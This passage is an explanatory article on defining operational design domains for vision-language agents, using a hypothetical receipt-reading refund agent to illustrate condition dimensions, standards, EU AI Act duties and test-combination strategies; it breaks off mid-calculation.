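# Operational Design Domains for Testing Vision-Language Agents

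## What an operational design domain is and why a vision-language agent needs one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work and for which they make claims about it. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might limit a car to motorways, in daylight and fair weather, below a certain speed. Engineers have begun to apply the idea to other machines, and it also suits vision-language agents, a newer class of software. These agents use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, to interpret what a camera or screen shows. They then act through software tools, a screen or a machine.

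A hypothetical refund agent reads customers' photographs of receipts and can approve small refunds on its own. If it misreads a total or accepts a receipt from another shop, the retailer pays out money it does not owe.

### From image to action

An image is preprocessed before it reaches the model, and this can discard a lot of detail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its resizing rule. The software finds the largest size that keeps the image's proportions, has no side longer than 1,568 pixels, and uses at most 1,568 visual tokens. (Models on a high-resolution tier allow 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens.) A visual token is a block of 28 by 28 pixels, the unit in which the model processes an image, so an image of width w and height h uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, with each quotient rounded up.

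Suppose a customer of the refund agent sends a phone photograph of 3,024 by 4,032 pixels. Shrinking the long side to 1,568 pixels still leaves an image that uses 42 × 56 = 2,352 tokens, which is too many for the standard tier. The software therefore has to shrink the image to about 950 by 1,270 pixels, which leaves only a tenth of the original pixels. A printed digit that was 30 pixels tall is now less than 10 pixels tall. A picture that looks sharp to the customer may therefore be barely legible to the model, and a limit on image resolution is ambiguous unless its author specifies whether it applies before or after resizing. Resizing rules also differ between suppliers and models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* applies the rules of whichever model the developer selects, and takes a level of detail as another input.

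The model's output is text, which can include a call to a tool. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide to letting Claude operate a desktop, the model responds to a screenshot with a sentence about opening the web browser, a left click at coordinates (512, 742), and a request for a new screenshot. The developer's application, not the model, carries out each tool call, sends back the result and calls the model again.

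Vision-language agents differ in where their images come from, and this decides which conditions matter.

Screen-reading agents work from screenshots, which vary in screen size, scaling, layout and whatever other people have put on the page, including text meant to be taken as an instruction. Lighting and camera shake don't matter because software draws the image. Scaling alone can cause failures. Based on the company's internal experiments, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls shrinking screenshots before sending them the single most effective improvement, because clicks otherwise land in the wrong place. Anthropic's interface shrinks an oversized photograph by default but returns an error for an oversized screenshot from the computer-use tools.

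Document-reading agents take scans, forms, invoices or receipts and turn them into data or decisions. The refund agent is one of these, but it also has the problems that come with camera images, because customers photograph their receipts by hand. Anthropic mentions extracting content from forms as a use of its models, but advises against using them for tasks that require perfect precision unless a person oversees them.

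*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes camera-equipped agents, such as robots and vehicles, as sensing, understanding, deciding and acting in sequence. A vision-language-action model (VLA) merges the middle steps, turning images and a text instruction directly into movements. Most published evidence about operating conditions concerns cameras on machines, so a finding about rain on a windscreen needs further argument before it can be applied to reading a receipt.

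### The definition from automated driving

*J3016* (2021), the taxonomy of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

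DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a paper from the French transport ministry, traces the idea to a definition that the US Department of Transportation attempted in 2016. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, encouraged companies to document an operational design domain for every automated system they tested or deployed on public roads. SAE used the term "driving mode" in the first version of its taxonomy but later dropped it as imprecise because it left out many of the relevant conditions.

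Several of SAE's rules apply to agents with little change. A feature has exactly one ODD, which can contain many variables, and the feature works as designed only while all of them are within their limits. A receipt photograph that is bright enough but too blurred is therefore outside the ODD. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set the limits for reasons of revenue or risk management, not only technical capability. Similarly, a retailer might exclude receipts from its franchise shops even if the model reads them well.

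A domain records the makers' decision about where people should use a system, so outsiders cannot fully recover it by testing where the system fails. AVSC (2020), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, drew this conclusion for cars and made the manufacturer responsible for describing the domain in enough detail for customers, regulators and road operators.

### Conditions in use and conditions in training

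Driving engineers distinguish a system's ODD from the conditions it meets after release. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard for describing driving domains, calls the conditions a system may meet in deployment the target operational domain, and the conditions it is meeting now the current operational domain. FAME's *Target operational domain* (2024), a glossary entry based on the published standard, likewise states that the target domain may contain conditions outside the ODD. The retailer's ODD might specify one printed receipt, lying flat, in indoor light, but customers will also send crumpled receipts, faded receipts and photographs of a laptop screen. The draft standard states that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, which is why designers have to plan for conditions outside the ODD.

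Even within the domain, the mix of conditions affects any figure a tester reports. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a made-up classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly measures an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats correctly measures 86%. At the actual German ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the figure is 90.7%. An accuracy figure for the refund agent has the same problem unless the retailer knows roughly how often customers send each kind of photograph.

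The term "out-of-distribution", by contrast, describes an input relative to the model's training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the usual formal definition. The in-distribution set contains every input drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and a perfect detector outputs 0 for any input in that set and 1 for any other. This definition does not depend on the system's intended use, or even on whether the model's output for the input is correct.

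A condition can therefore lie inside the domain and be missing from training. Hodge and colleagues picture the ODD as one region and the part of it that the model has captured as a smaller, imperfect region within it. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it. Sometimes the data are adequate and the training process still leaves a gap, so that the model fails on a sign it had every opportunity to learn. (They use "out-of-distribution" broadly, for departures from the ODD as well as from what the model has learned; the narrower sense, departure from the training data, keeps the two problems apart.)

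An input can also be familiar to the model but outside the agent's domain, and this case matters at least as much for a general model. A vision-language model was very probably trained on images of restaurant menus, so a detector for unfamiliar images would be unlikely to flag one. But a menu is outside the refund agent's domain, and approving a refund based on one would be a failure.

Lighting shows how the two descriptions can differ. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same. In the retailer's case, a receipt photographed at night has the same printed total as it did at noon, but the pixels are different. The retailer decides whether night-time photographs belong to the domain, but it usually cannot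 inspect the training data to find out whether the model has learned to read them, because the model's developer holds that data. Even a careful written description does not fully determine the model's inputs. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes a domain that people describe by weather, road features and traffic from the distribution of measurements that a sensor produces in it. For example, a written domain may list "indoor light" as a single entry, but each make of phone records that light as different pixels.

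### Khlaaf's argument for an operating envelope

The case for giving general AI models an operational design domain comes from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023). Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, wrote the paper at the security firm Trail of Bits, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026. It starts from the vocabulary of system safety, where safety means preventing a system from harming people, assets or its surroundings. Whether the system does what its makers intended is a separate question, since a system can meet its specification and still do harm.

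A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Both depend on how the model is used. A misread digit on a receipt costs a few pounds, while the same mistake on a prescription could injure someone. Risk therefore has to be assessed for a particular use, and a general model has so many uses that Khlaaf calls evaluating its risk and safety "intractable" unless someone states an operating envelope. According to her, most audits of algorithms examine general properties without one. The people who deploy the model then cannot know under which constraints it stops behaving as intended.

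Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. She argues that it would be unproductive to assume evaluators must first work out how to test general models on all conceivable tasks. The comparison supports testing agents for narrowly defined uses. But Khlaaf also points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns, so evaluators of a narrowly defined agent still lack much of the confidence that engineers get from a conventional design.

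"Intractable" is also too strong a word for measurement itself. A tester can measure how much worse a model reads printed digits as blur increases without specifying what the model will be used for. But to judge whether the decline matters, the tester needs to know what depends on the digits.

Khlaaf proposes a taxonomy of five categories to make the envelope concrete. An assessor goes through every category, records the hazards that arise from their combinations, scores each hazard, adds mitigations and then scores the hazards again. The entries below for the refund agent are illustrations.

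| Category | What Khlaaf lists under it | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Fields of use, such as health, law, finance and commerce | Refunds in retail |
| Users | End users, data subjects, model owners, and nine roles for a human in the loop | Customers; a clerk who takes doubtful cases |
| Vector | Attack surfaces and interfaces, including sensors, data, the model and software | The customer's camera; the uploaded image |
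| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Customers whose tremor blurs their photographs |
| Assets | Data, computing resources, money, people and others | The refund budget; records of purchases |

These categories identify who might be harmed and how. The taxonomy lists sensors among the vectors but sets no range for light, camera angle, blur or resolution. One of Khlaaf's worked hazards is a skin-cancer image classifier used on non-white skin. She records it under training data and race and rates it critical and probable, but her template has no field for the lighting or the camera. She invites users to add subcategories and refers them to a driving framework for examples, so they can fill this gap within her taxonomy. Estimating the likelihood of each harm is harder, and Khlaaf puts it outside the scope of her paper.

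In 2023 she wrote that nobody had extended ODDs beyond features specific to cars. That is less true now that *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) has proposed a framework for farming and Wiesbrock has modeled a domain for automatic trains. Both concern machines that move through physical space. No one appears to have published a complete domain for an agent that reads screens or documents.

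### Agents sold for open-ended use

Vendors can object that people buy general agents because nobody has to list the tasks in advance. The overview in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes desktop automation as interaction with any application or interface, and a developer who attached a list of approved applications would take away much of what the customer paid for. The list would also be out of date as soon as a customer installed something new.

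The operational design domain should be stated for each deployment, so the model itself can remain general. Khlaaf asks for a separate risk assessment for every intended use, with outside users in mind who often had no part in a system's development. SAE similarly attaches a domain to each feature, so one car can have a motorway feature and a parking feature with different limits. The same model may run a retailer's refund agent and summarise contracts for a law firm, and the retailer does not need to describe the law firm's conditions.

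This moves work onto the retailer. AVSC could ask manufacturers to describe a car's domain because they had designed the car, whereas a company that rents a model knows far less about it and has to learn the rest by testing. The reply is also weaker for a personal assistant whose user directs it to a new website every hour, because that deployment is open-ended. SAE International classes a driving system with an unlimited domain as Level 5, which requires it to be able to drive on any road where a typically skilled person reasonably could. By analogy, the vendor of an assistant with no stated domain would have to show that it can handle any application a competent office worker can use, which is a much larger claim than the retailer's.

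## Writing down the operating conditions

The retailer has to describe the refund agent's operating conditions in a form that a tester can check. For cars, AVSC recommends starting from particular places. The developer maps the routes that the vehicle will use, records the roads and local weather along them, tests the vehicle there to find out what it needs to avoid, and then describes the permitted and forbidden conditions. AVSC prefers this to starting from a class of road, such as "minor arterial", because people apply such labels inconsistently and the labels leave out many features of individual roads. For the refund agent, the receipts that the retailer's own tills print would similarly be a better starting point than a class such as "customer-service documents".

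A similar procedure for an agent has six steps:

1. List the agent's tasks and the actions it may take. The refund agent reads the shop, date, items and total, looks up the purchase in the retailer's records, and approves refunds of up to £25. It may not change a customer's details or issue vouchers.
2. List the condition dimensions, meaning each property of the image or its surroundings that could change the result.
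3. Give each dimension a range or a list of values, with a unit and a method of measurement.
4. State the exclusions, including those that seem obvious.
5. Specify how the software or a person will observe each condition in use.
6. Name the fallback, which is what the system does when conditions leave the domain.

Tasks come first because they determine how strict the other entries need to be. An agent that pays out money needs a legible total, while one that only sorts receipts by shop can work with a blurred one. The limit on an action can also depend on the conditions. In ISO's example, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. The retailer could let the agent approve up to £25 from a clear photograph and up to £10 from a dim one.

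The first draft will contain guesses. ISO expects developers to extend or narrow a domain as development proceeds, so the early numbers mainly give testers something definite to check.

### What the driving standards provide

ISO published ISO 34503, its standard for describing driving domains, in August 2023. It sorts operating conditions into three classes. Scenery covers everything with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself.

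Each class branches into finer attributes, and a developer who includes an attribute also includes everything beneath it. If a car can handle only light rain, its developer cannot simply write "rain", because that would include downpours. The developer must add a finer attribute with a limit, which is 2.5 mm of rain per hour in ISO's example. Limits can also involve time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute. Developers may add their own attributes if they put them in the right place in the hierarchy, justify them and avoid conflicts with existing ones.

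The standard does not include test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them, so a description can follow the standard and still give no evidence of how well the car drives. BSI, the British standards body, has turned its earlier specification into a guide to ISO 34503, with more examples and detail on the grammar of a description (BSI, 2025).

ISO's format lets a developer include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when another condition holds. Developers also need a rule for conditions they never mention. A restrictive definition excludes unmentioned conditions from the domain, while a permissive one includes them. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that standardises development tools, gives the example of a blank definition. It allows nothing in restrictive mode, but in permissive mode it allows everything in the underlying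 list of attributes.

ASAM recommends the restrictive mode as the overall default, and *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which describes domains in a configuration language, leaves permissive definitions aside for now. The main argument for restrictive definitions is that they exclude conditions nobody foresaw, since an engineer is unlikely to have specifically designed a system for those conditions, as SAE's definition requires. If the retailer never thought of a photograph of a receipt on a laptop screen, a restrictive definition still puts it outside the refund agent's domain, whereas with a permissive one the retailer would have claimed that the agent could handle it. ASAM allows permissive definitions for very wide domains, where they are shorter.

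Even with the restrictive default, the software may not detect conditions outside the domain. Suppose a customer's thumb covers the date on a receipt and the retailer has no entry for covered text. The photograph is outside the domain, but the software has no check for covered text, so the agent may approve the refund anyway.

The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" can also mislead. AVSC calls a condition "permissive" when the vehicle can handle it, regardless of how the description treats unlisted conditions by default. ASAM warns that lawyers would call "the court allows X" permissive, although the same kind of sentence in a domain description is restrictive. Writing out the full rule, "anything not listed is outside the domain," is safer than relying on either term.

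### Statements that software can check

ASAM developed its OpenODD format because simulators and test software need more precision than a written description usually offers. According to its concept paper, both people and machines should be able to read the descriptions, and engineers should be able to search, exchange and extend them, and to measure and verify their attributes. Units are compulsory except for pure ratios. Without units, a reader could misread the speeds in the example of a car that slows down in the rain, because *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the British forerunner of ISO 34503, gives the same example with the same two numbers in miles per hour.

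ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. Developers can write a domain in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet or in ASAM's language for driving scenarios, and can convert between these formats. An equally rigorous spreadsheet would work well for describing the retailer's receipts, which don't require a driving standard.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a domain as a set of logical statements. Each statement either has the form A ⋈ d, where A is an attribute, d is a value, and ⋈ is one of =, <, >, ≤ and ≥, or is the negation of another statement. Not every relation makes sense for every attribute. For example, speed can be ordered, as in "speed < 60 km/h", but "road type > motorway" is meaningless. Each statement is true or false for a vehicle at a given time and place.

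For the refund agent, each statement is true or false of a given image. If the domain consists of statements S₁ to Sₙ, an image i is inside it only when

S₁(i) ∧ S₂(i) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(i)

is true, where ∧ means "and". Two of the statements might be "text height ≥ 12 pixels" and "rotation ≤ 30°". An image with text 14 pixels high, rotated by 35°, makes the second one false and is therefore outside.

ASAM requires every situation to be classified as either inside or outside the operational design domain, even if the description began with a vague term. Small gaps between categories can make this impossible. In AVSC's table of rainfall, light rain ends at 0.10 inches per hour and moderate rain begins at 0.11, so a rate of 0.105 belongs to neither. Using the same boundary for adjacent bands, such as "under 200" and "200 or more", avoids the problem.

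With the domain in this form, the retailer can apply the same rule to test images and customers' photographs. It can also compare the domain with what customers send. ASAM gives an example of such a comparison with a city and a vehicle. The city is expected to have fog, snow, cyclists and dense traffic, none of which the vehicle can handle, so it is not allowed to drive itself there. The retailer could check a month of past photographs against its statements and calculate what share fall outside the domain. If 60% do, the agent may be safe within its domain and still not be worth deploying.

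People writing a domain can make sure they have decided on every attribute in their list, but the list itself can always be incomplete, as ASAM acknowledges.

### Dimensions for agents

Some attributes of roads have close counterparts in documents and on screens. ISO distinguishes clear lane markings from blurred and missing ones, and printed text can fade similarly. ISO also lets developers classify road signs by the language of their text. Other attributes are new, because an agent's performance depends on how an image was made and processed as well as on what it shows.

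| Dimension | Origin | Possible measurement | Agents concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumination | ISO 34503 | Lux at the object, or brightness in the image | Camera-equipped, document-reading |
| Condition of print | Adapted from lane markings | Contrast between text and background | Document-reading |
| Language of text | Adapted from road signs | List of languages | All |
| Place of use | Adapted from zones | List of shops, applications or websites | All |
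| Text height | Added | Pixels, after resizing | All that read text |
| Rotation | Added | Degrees from upright | Camera-equipped, document-reading |
| Compression | Added | File format and quality setting | All |
| Screen scaling | Added | Screen size in pixels and scaling percentage | Screen-reading |
| Source of the image | Added | Live camera, stored file, scan or screenshot | All |
| Possible authors of text | Added | List of people who could put text in the image | All |

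The domain should list text height separately from image resolution, because a large image can contain tiny text. Its author should measure text height after any resizing, at the size the model receives. In the earlier resizing example, the digits shrink from 30 pixels to about 9, which would be outside a domain with a minimum of 12. But if the receipt fills only half the width and half the height of the photograph, and the software crops the image to the receipt before resizing, the digits are about 19 pixels tall and the same photograph is inside the domain. A domain therefore has to specify the processing steps as well as the camera's output.

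Compression is easy to overlook because the customer rarely chooses it. Messaging services often compress photographs again before delivering them, which can blur small print. A retailer that accepts photographs through both its own app and a messaging service should treat the two routes as different sources, even if customers use the same phones.

Screen scaling matters for agents that read screens in much the same way as text height. A desktop at 150% scaling shows larger text but less of each page, so a button may move out of view. The developer can usually control this by running the agent on a virtual screen of known size.

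Under ISO's rule for zones, everything inside a zone belongs to the domain unless the developer explicitly excludes it. If a developer applies this rule to a screen-reading agent and lists the retailer's website as an approved place, the domain also includes the customer reviews and advertisements on the site. Strangers write that text, so the possible authors of text need a separate entry. For a receipt, they are the retailer's till, the customer and anyone else who has handled the paper. The entry records who could put an instruction in front of the model, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

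### Physical units and image measurements

A test plan can describe lighting by its physical cause or by its effect on the image. Lux measures the light that falls on a surface. Khastgir's specification lists it as a unit, and AVSC gives typical outdoor levels: about 10,750 lux in full daylight, 1,075 on an overcast day, 107 on a very dark day and 11 at twilight. Lux is a good unit for a test plan because a tester with a lamp and a light meter can reproduce any of these levels, and the reading doesn't depend on the phone.

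A lighting limit in lux is less useful once customers start sending photographs, because the retailer can't measure the light in their kitchens. Phones also compensate for poor light by using a longer exposure or making the sensor more sensitive, so a photograph taken at 100 lux may look as bright as one taken at 500 lux but have more noise and motion blur.

Image measurements have the opposite strengths. Software can compute the average pixel brightness of every upload. A common score for sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian, a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness, such as the edge of a printed letter. Blur softens these edges, so the filter's output varies less across the image and the score falls. But both measurements depend on what is in the picture. A dark tablecloth lowers the average brightness of a well-lit photograph, and a sharp picture of blank paper has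 a low sharpness score. Measuring only the area of the receipt, scaled to a fixed width, reduces these effects but doesn't remove them.

The phone's exposure settings offer a partial bridge between the two. Photographers' standard formula for a light meter gives

E ≈ 250 × N² / (t × S),

where E is the illuminance in lux, N is the f-number of the lens, t is the exposure time in seconds and S is the sensitivity setting. A photograph at f/1.8, 1/50 of a second and sensitivity 400 suggests about 100 lux. This is a rough estimate. Phones judge exposure from the light that the scene reflects, so the result can be several times too high when white paper fills the frame, and many phones merge several exposures into one picture. The retailer would have to calibrate the estimate by photographing receipts beside a light meter.

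AVSC accepts that some entries are proxies. In a description of a car's domain, "moderate rain" stands for how much the rain obstructs the car's sensors, though the car may not measure rainfall itself. The label also gives people a reasonable idea of when the service will run. AVSC cautions that such labels may be unsuitable for judging afterwards how the system should have behaved. The retailer can likewise mention a well-lit room in its instructions to customers, as long as the domain itself contains the numbers that the software checks.

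### How wide to make the ranges

A wide range lets the agent serve more customers, but it is also a larger claim about the conditions in which the agent works. An entry of 50 to 10,000 lux covers every light level in between, and a tester who takes all the photographs at 500 lux has hardly tested it. Dividing the range into bands makes such gaps visible. It also multiplies the number of combinations to test, since each band has to be combined with every value of the other dimensions.

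Narrow ranges of operating conditions make good results easier to achieve but can make them less informative. If a retailer accepts only perfectly sharp, upright photographs taken in bright light, the agent may read 99% of them correctly while turning away most customers. Some of those customers may have a tremor or poor eyesight and be unable to take a better photograph. Readers therefore need to know the exposure, meaning how often the accepted conditions occur, as well as the accuracy.

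The choice also depends on which conditions the retailer can enforce. Its app can open the camera directly and refuse stored files, fix the compression setting, and reject photographs that are too blurred. It cannot make a customer flatten a crumpled receipt or stop someone from writing on it. If the retailer asks for a flat receipt but the software does not check for one, the domain description should either include creased receipts or say that this condition relies on customers to comply.

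DGITM calls conditions that something other than the system guarantees "exported constraints." Its paper treats a vehicle together with such constraints as a different system with a different domain. By the same reasoning, the refund agent needs one entry for working behind a camera app and another for reading email attachments, even though the model is the same.

DGITM also requires every descriptor to be measurable and observable, either by the system or through its exported constraints, and would leave out attributes the system cannot detect. AVSC is slightly less strict, calling for terms the vehicle can identify or infer and allowing information from a fleet's control centre.

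Applying DGITM's rule strictly to agents could hide a problem. The refund agent cannot reliably tell who wrote a note on a receipt. If the retailer deletes that dimension because software cannot observe it, customers will still write notes, but the domain will no longer show that anyone considered them. It is better to keep the dimension, mark it as unreliable to observe, and test with and without the notes. The retailer can then limit the damage in other ways, such as by checking the total against its own purchase record.

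The fallback needs the same practical detail. Under the ISO standard, a car about to leave its domain moves to a state of minimal risk, hands control to a person or continues with reduced capability. The refund agent can ask for a new photograph or pass the case to a clerk, and the delay does little harm. A screen-reading agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may cause problems, so its developer has to decide where it can stop safely.

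A fallback to a person works only if someone is available. ISO's definition of the domain leaves out the driver's role. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Rødseth and colleagues use a broader "operational envelope" for ships, which also includes fallbacks and the capabilities of human operators. The broader version suits the refund agent. If the clerk works only from nine to five, the specification should have the agent hold doubtful cases overnight.

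### Repairing a bad entry

A first draft of the retailer's domain might contain this line:

> The customer must photograph the receipt in good lighting.

It sounds reasonable, and nobody can test it. The line has no unit and no limits, so two testers could choose very different lamps and both claim to have followed it. It doesn't rule out glare, which some people would count as too much good lighting. It puts the duty on the customer, who cannot know what the model needs, and it gives no hint of what happens when the light is bad. A repaired entry could read:

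> The operating range for illuminance at the receipt is 50 to 10,000 lux, tested in three bands (50 to under 200, 200 to under 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000). In tests, a light meter beside the receipt measures the illuminance. In use, the app estimates it from the exposure settings. The app also rejects a photograph if the median brightness of the receipt area is below 80 on a scale of 0 to 255, or if more than 2% of that area is at 250 or above. It asks for a new photograph after the first rejection and sends the case to a clerk after the second.

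The numbers are invented, and tests may show that the agent fails at 80 lux or works well at 30. Tests can reveal such errors only because the entry gives specific numbers. The brightness checks catch problems that the lux range can miss, such as a deep shadow or a patch of glare on a receipt in an otherwise well-lit room.

### The refund agent's domain

The full specification uses six dimensions. Its limits are also illustrations and would need testing.

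| Dimension | Values inside the domain | Observation in use | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Dim: 50 to under 200 lux; indoor: 200 to under 1,000 lux; daylight: 1,000 to 10,000 lux | Estimate from exposure settings; brightness of the receipt area | New photograph |
| Rotation, in either direction | Up to 5°; over 5° and up to 15°; over 15° and up to 30° | Angle of the printed lines | New photograph |
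| Sharpness | Soft: score of 100 to under 300; sharp: 300 or more | Variance of the Laplacian over the receipt area, at a fixed width | New photograph |
| Text height | Small: 12 to under 20 pixels; large: 20 pixels or more | Height of the digits in the total, after cropping and resizing | New photograph from closer up |
| Receipt type | Staffed till; self-checkout; printed online order | Layout, and receipt number in the purchase records | Clerk |
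| Extra text | Absent; present | Comparison with the expected layout; unreliable | Clerk if it covers the shop, date, items or total |

A slice is one combination of values, one from each row. The table has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 216 slices. One slice is a self-checkout receipt in dim light, rotated by up to 5°, with soft focus, small text and no extra writing. Dividing lighting into five bands would raise the total to 360. Adding another dimension with two values to the original table would double the 216 slices to 432.

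Extra text means any text in the picture that the retailer's system did not print, such as a handwritten phone number or a letter lying next to the receipt. Both values, present and absent, are inside the domain because customers write on receipts and the retailer cannot reliably stop them. The agent therefore has to work correctly when extra text is present.

Other conditions have a single value, so they do not add slices. The app must take the photograph itself and save it at a fixed compression setting. The photograph must show one whole receipt, in English, for a purchase from the past 30 days. The specification also names the model version and the resizing rule, since changing either could alter the results even if the photographs stay the same.

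The domain excludes receipts from franchise shops, photographs of screens, and receipts on which the total has faded or torn away. The restrictive default would exclude these anyway, but customers are known to send some of them, and listing them lets testers check that the agent refuses them. ISO similarly asks for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should refuse.

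The 216 slices combine the dimensions as if they were independent, but dim light leads to longer exposures and therefore more blur. ISO requires developers to state such relationships, and the retailer could add a conditional rule that photographs in dim light must be sharp. That would remove 36 slices and leave 180. The retailer has little basis for this rule without test results, so the first version keeps all 216.

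### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires part of this description for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, the provider (broadly, the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name) must supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. They must also describe circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they must include specifications for the input data.

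Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter their outputs.

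Neither article mentions operational design domains or sets a minimum accuracy. A provider that wrote "poor lighting may reduce accuracy" would at least have named a foreseeable circumstance, but the organisation using the system could do little with the warning. With a table of ranges, measurements and fallbacks, the organisation could decide which images to accept and when to involve a person.

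These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

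Approving refunds is not on the Annex III list, so the retailer probably has no duties under these two articles. A lender probably does if its agent reads payslips and bank statements to judge whether someone can repay a loan. If the lender built that agent on a rented model and put it into service under its own name, the lender would be the agent's provider and would have to write the instructions.

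## Choosing which combinations of conditions to test

The refund agent's six dimensions give 216 slices. At 50 photographs per slice, the retailer would need 10,800 photographs, which is laborious but possible. Covering every slice soon becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. Twenty dimensions with only two values each give 2²⁰ slices, or just over a million.

In *What to Test Next*, Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with vision-language models for driving. They described road scenes with eight dimensions, including weather, time of day, road surface and the kind of question put to the model. These gave 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 3,840 combinations, or slices. Their starting data held 2,950 test examples, with at least ten in each slice covered, so it covered at most 295 slices. Only 26 of the 960 slices with a construction zone had any tests. Adding finer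 values, such as heavy fog and sun glare, raised the total to more than 91 million slices.

A tester therefore has to choose which combinations to test, and the main options are to change one condition at a time, cover every pair of values, sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use, or search for failures.

### One condition at a time

The simplest plan starts from a baseline slice where the agent should do well, then changes one dimension at a time, keeping the rest at their baseline values. For the refund agent, the baseline could be a sharp, upright photograph of large print on a receipt from a staffed till, taken indoors, with no extra text. The dimensions have nine other values in total, so the plan needs ten slices. Diagnosis is easy because only one condition can be responsible when accuracy falls. But the plan doesn't test combinations of changes, such as a photograph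 that is both dim and rotated.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured how much this matters for small driving models in a simulator. They trained the models on rural roads in summer, during the day, in dry weather and with other cars around. They then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or type of road user, one at a time and in combination. Each test drive lasted 200 steps, or about seven seconds, and succeeded if the model reached the end without a failure such as a collision. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

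| Driving model | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Vision transformer trained from scratch | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer using image features from BLIP-2, a pretrained VLM | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

For the models without pretrained features, the first change caused by far the largest drop. The BLIP-2 version held up much better, but it took more than two seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. Its apparent recovery at three changes may be misleading, because that average covers only three environments, while the average for one change includes dry daytime city driving, where the model did worst.

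Results for individual combinations are more useful. The BLIP-2 model completed 60.6% of drives when the scene changed to a city and 92.1% when day changed to night. If the two effects were independent, it would complete about 0.606 × 0.921 = 56% of drives in a city at night, but it completed 84.8%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may restore edges that the model relies on. Other combinations were much worse. Changing both spring to summer and day to night lowered success by 81%, whereas changing only day to night lowered it by 31% on average.

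The study used simulated drives with coarse categories, and conditions will interact differently in receipt photographs. But the study is a good reason for the retailer not to infer the result for a dim, rotated photograph from separate tests of dimness and rotation, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Every pair of values

Pairwise testing chooses slices so that every value of each dimension appears at least once with every value of every other dimension. It comes from software engineering, where most failures involve interactions between only a few parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). The general version covers combinations of t values, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in a test set.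 A tester first has to divide continuous conditions into bands, as the refund agent's domain does for lighting and rotation.

Three of the agent's dimensions have three values and three have two. The number of pairs of values is therefore

3 × (3 × 3) + 9 × (3 × 2) + 3 × (2 × 2) = 93.

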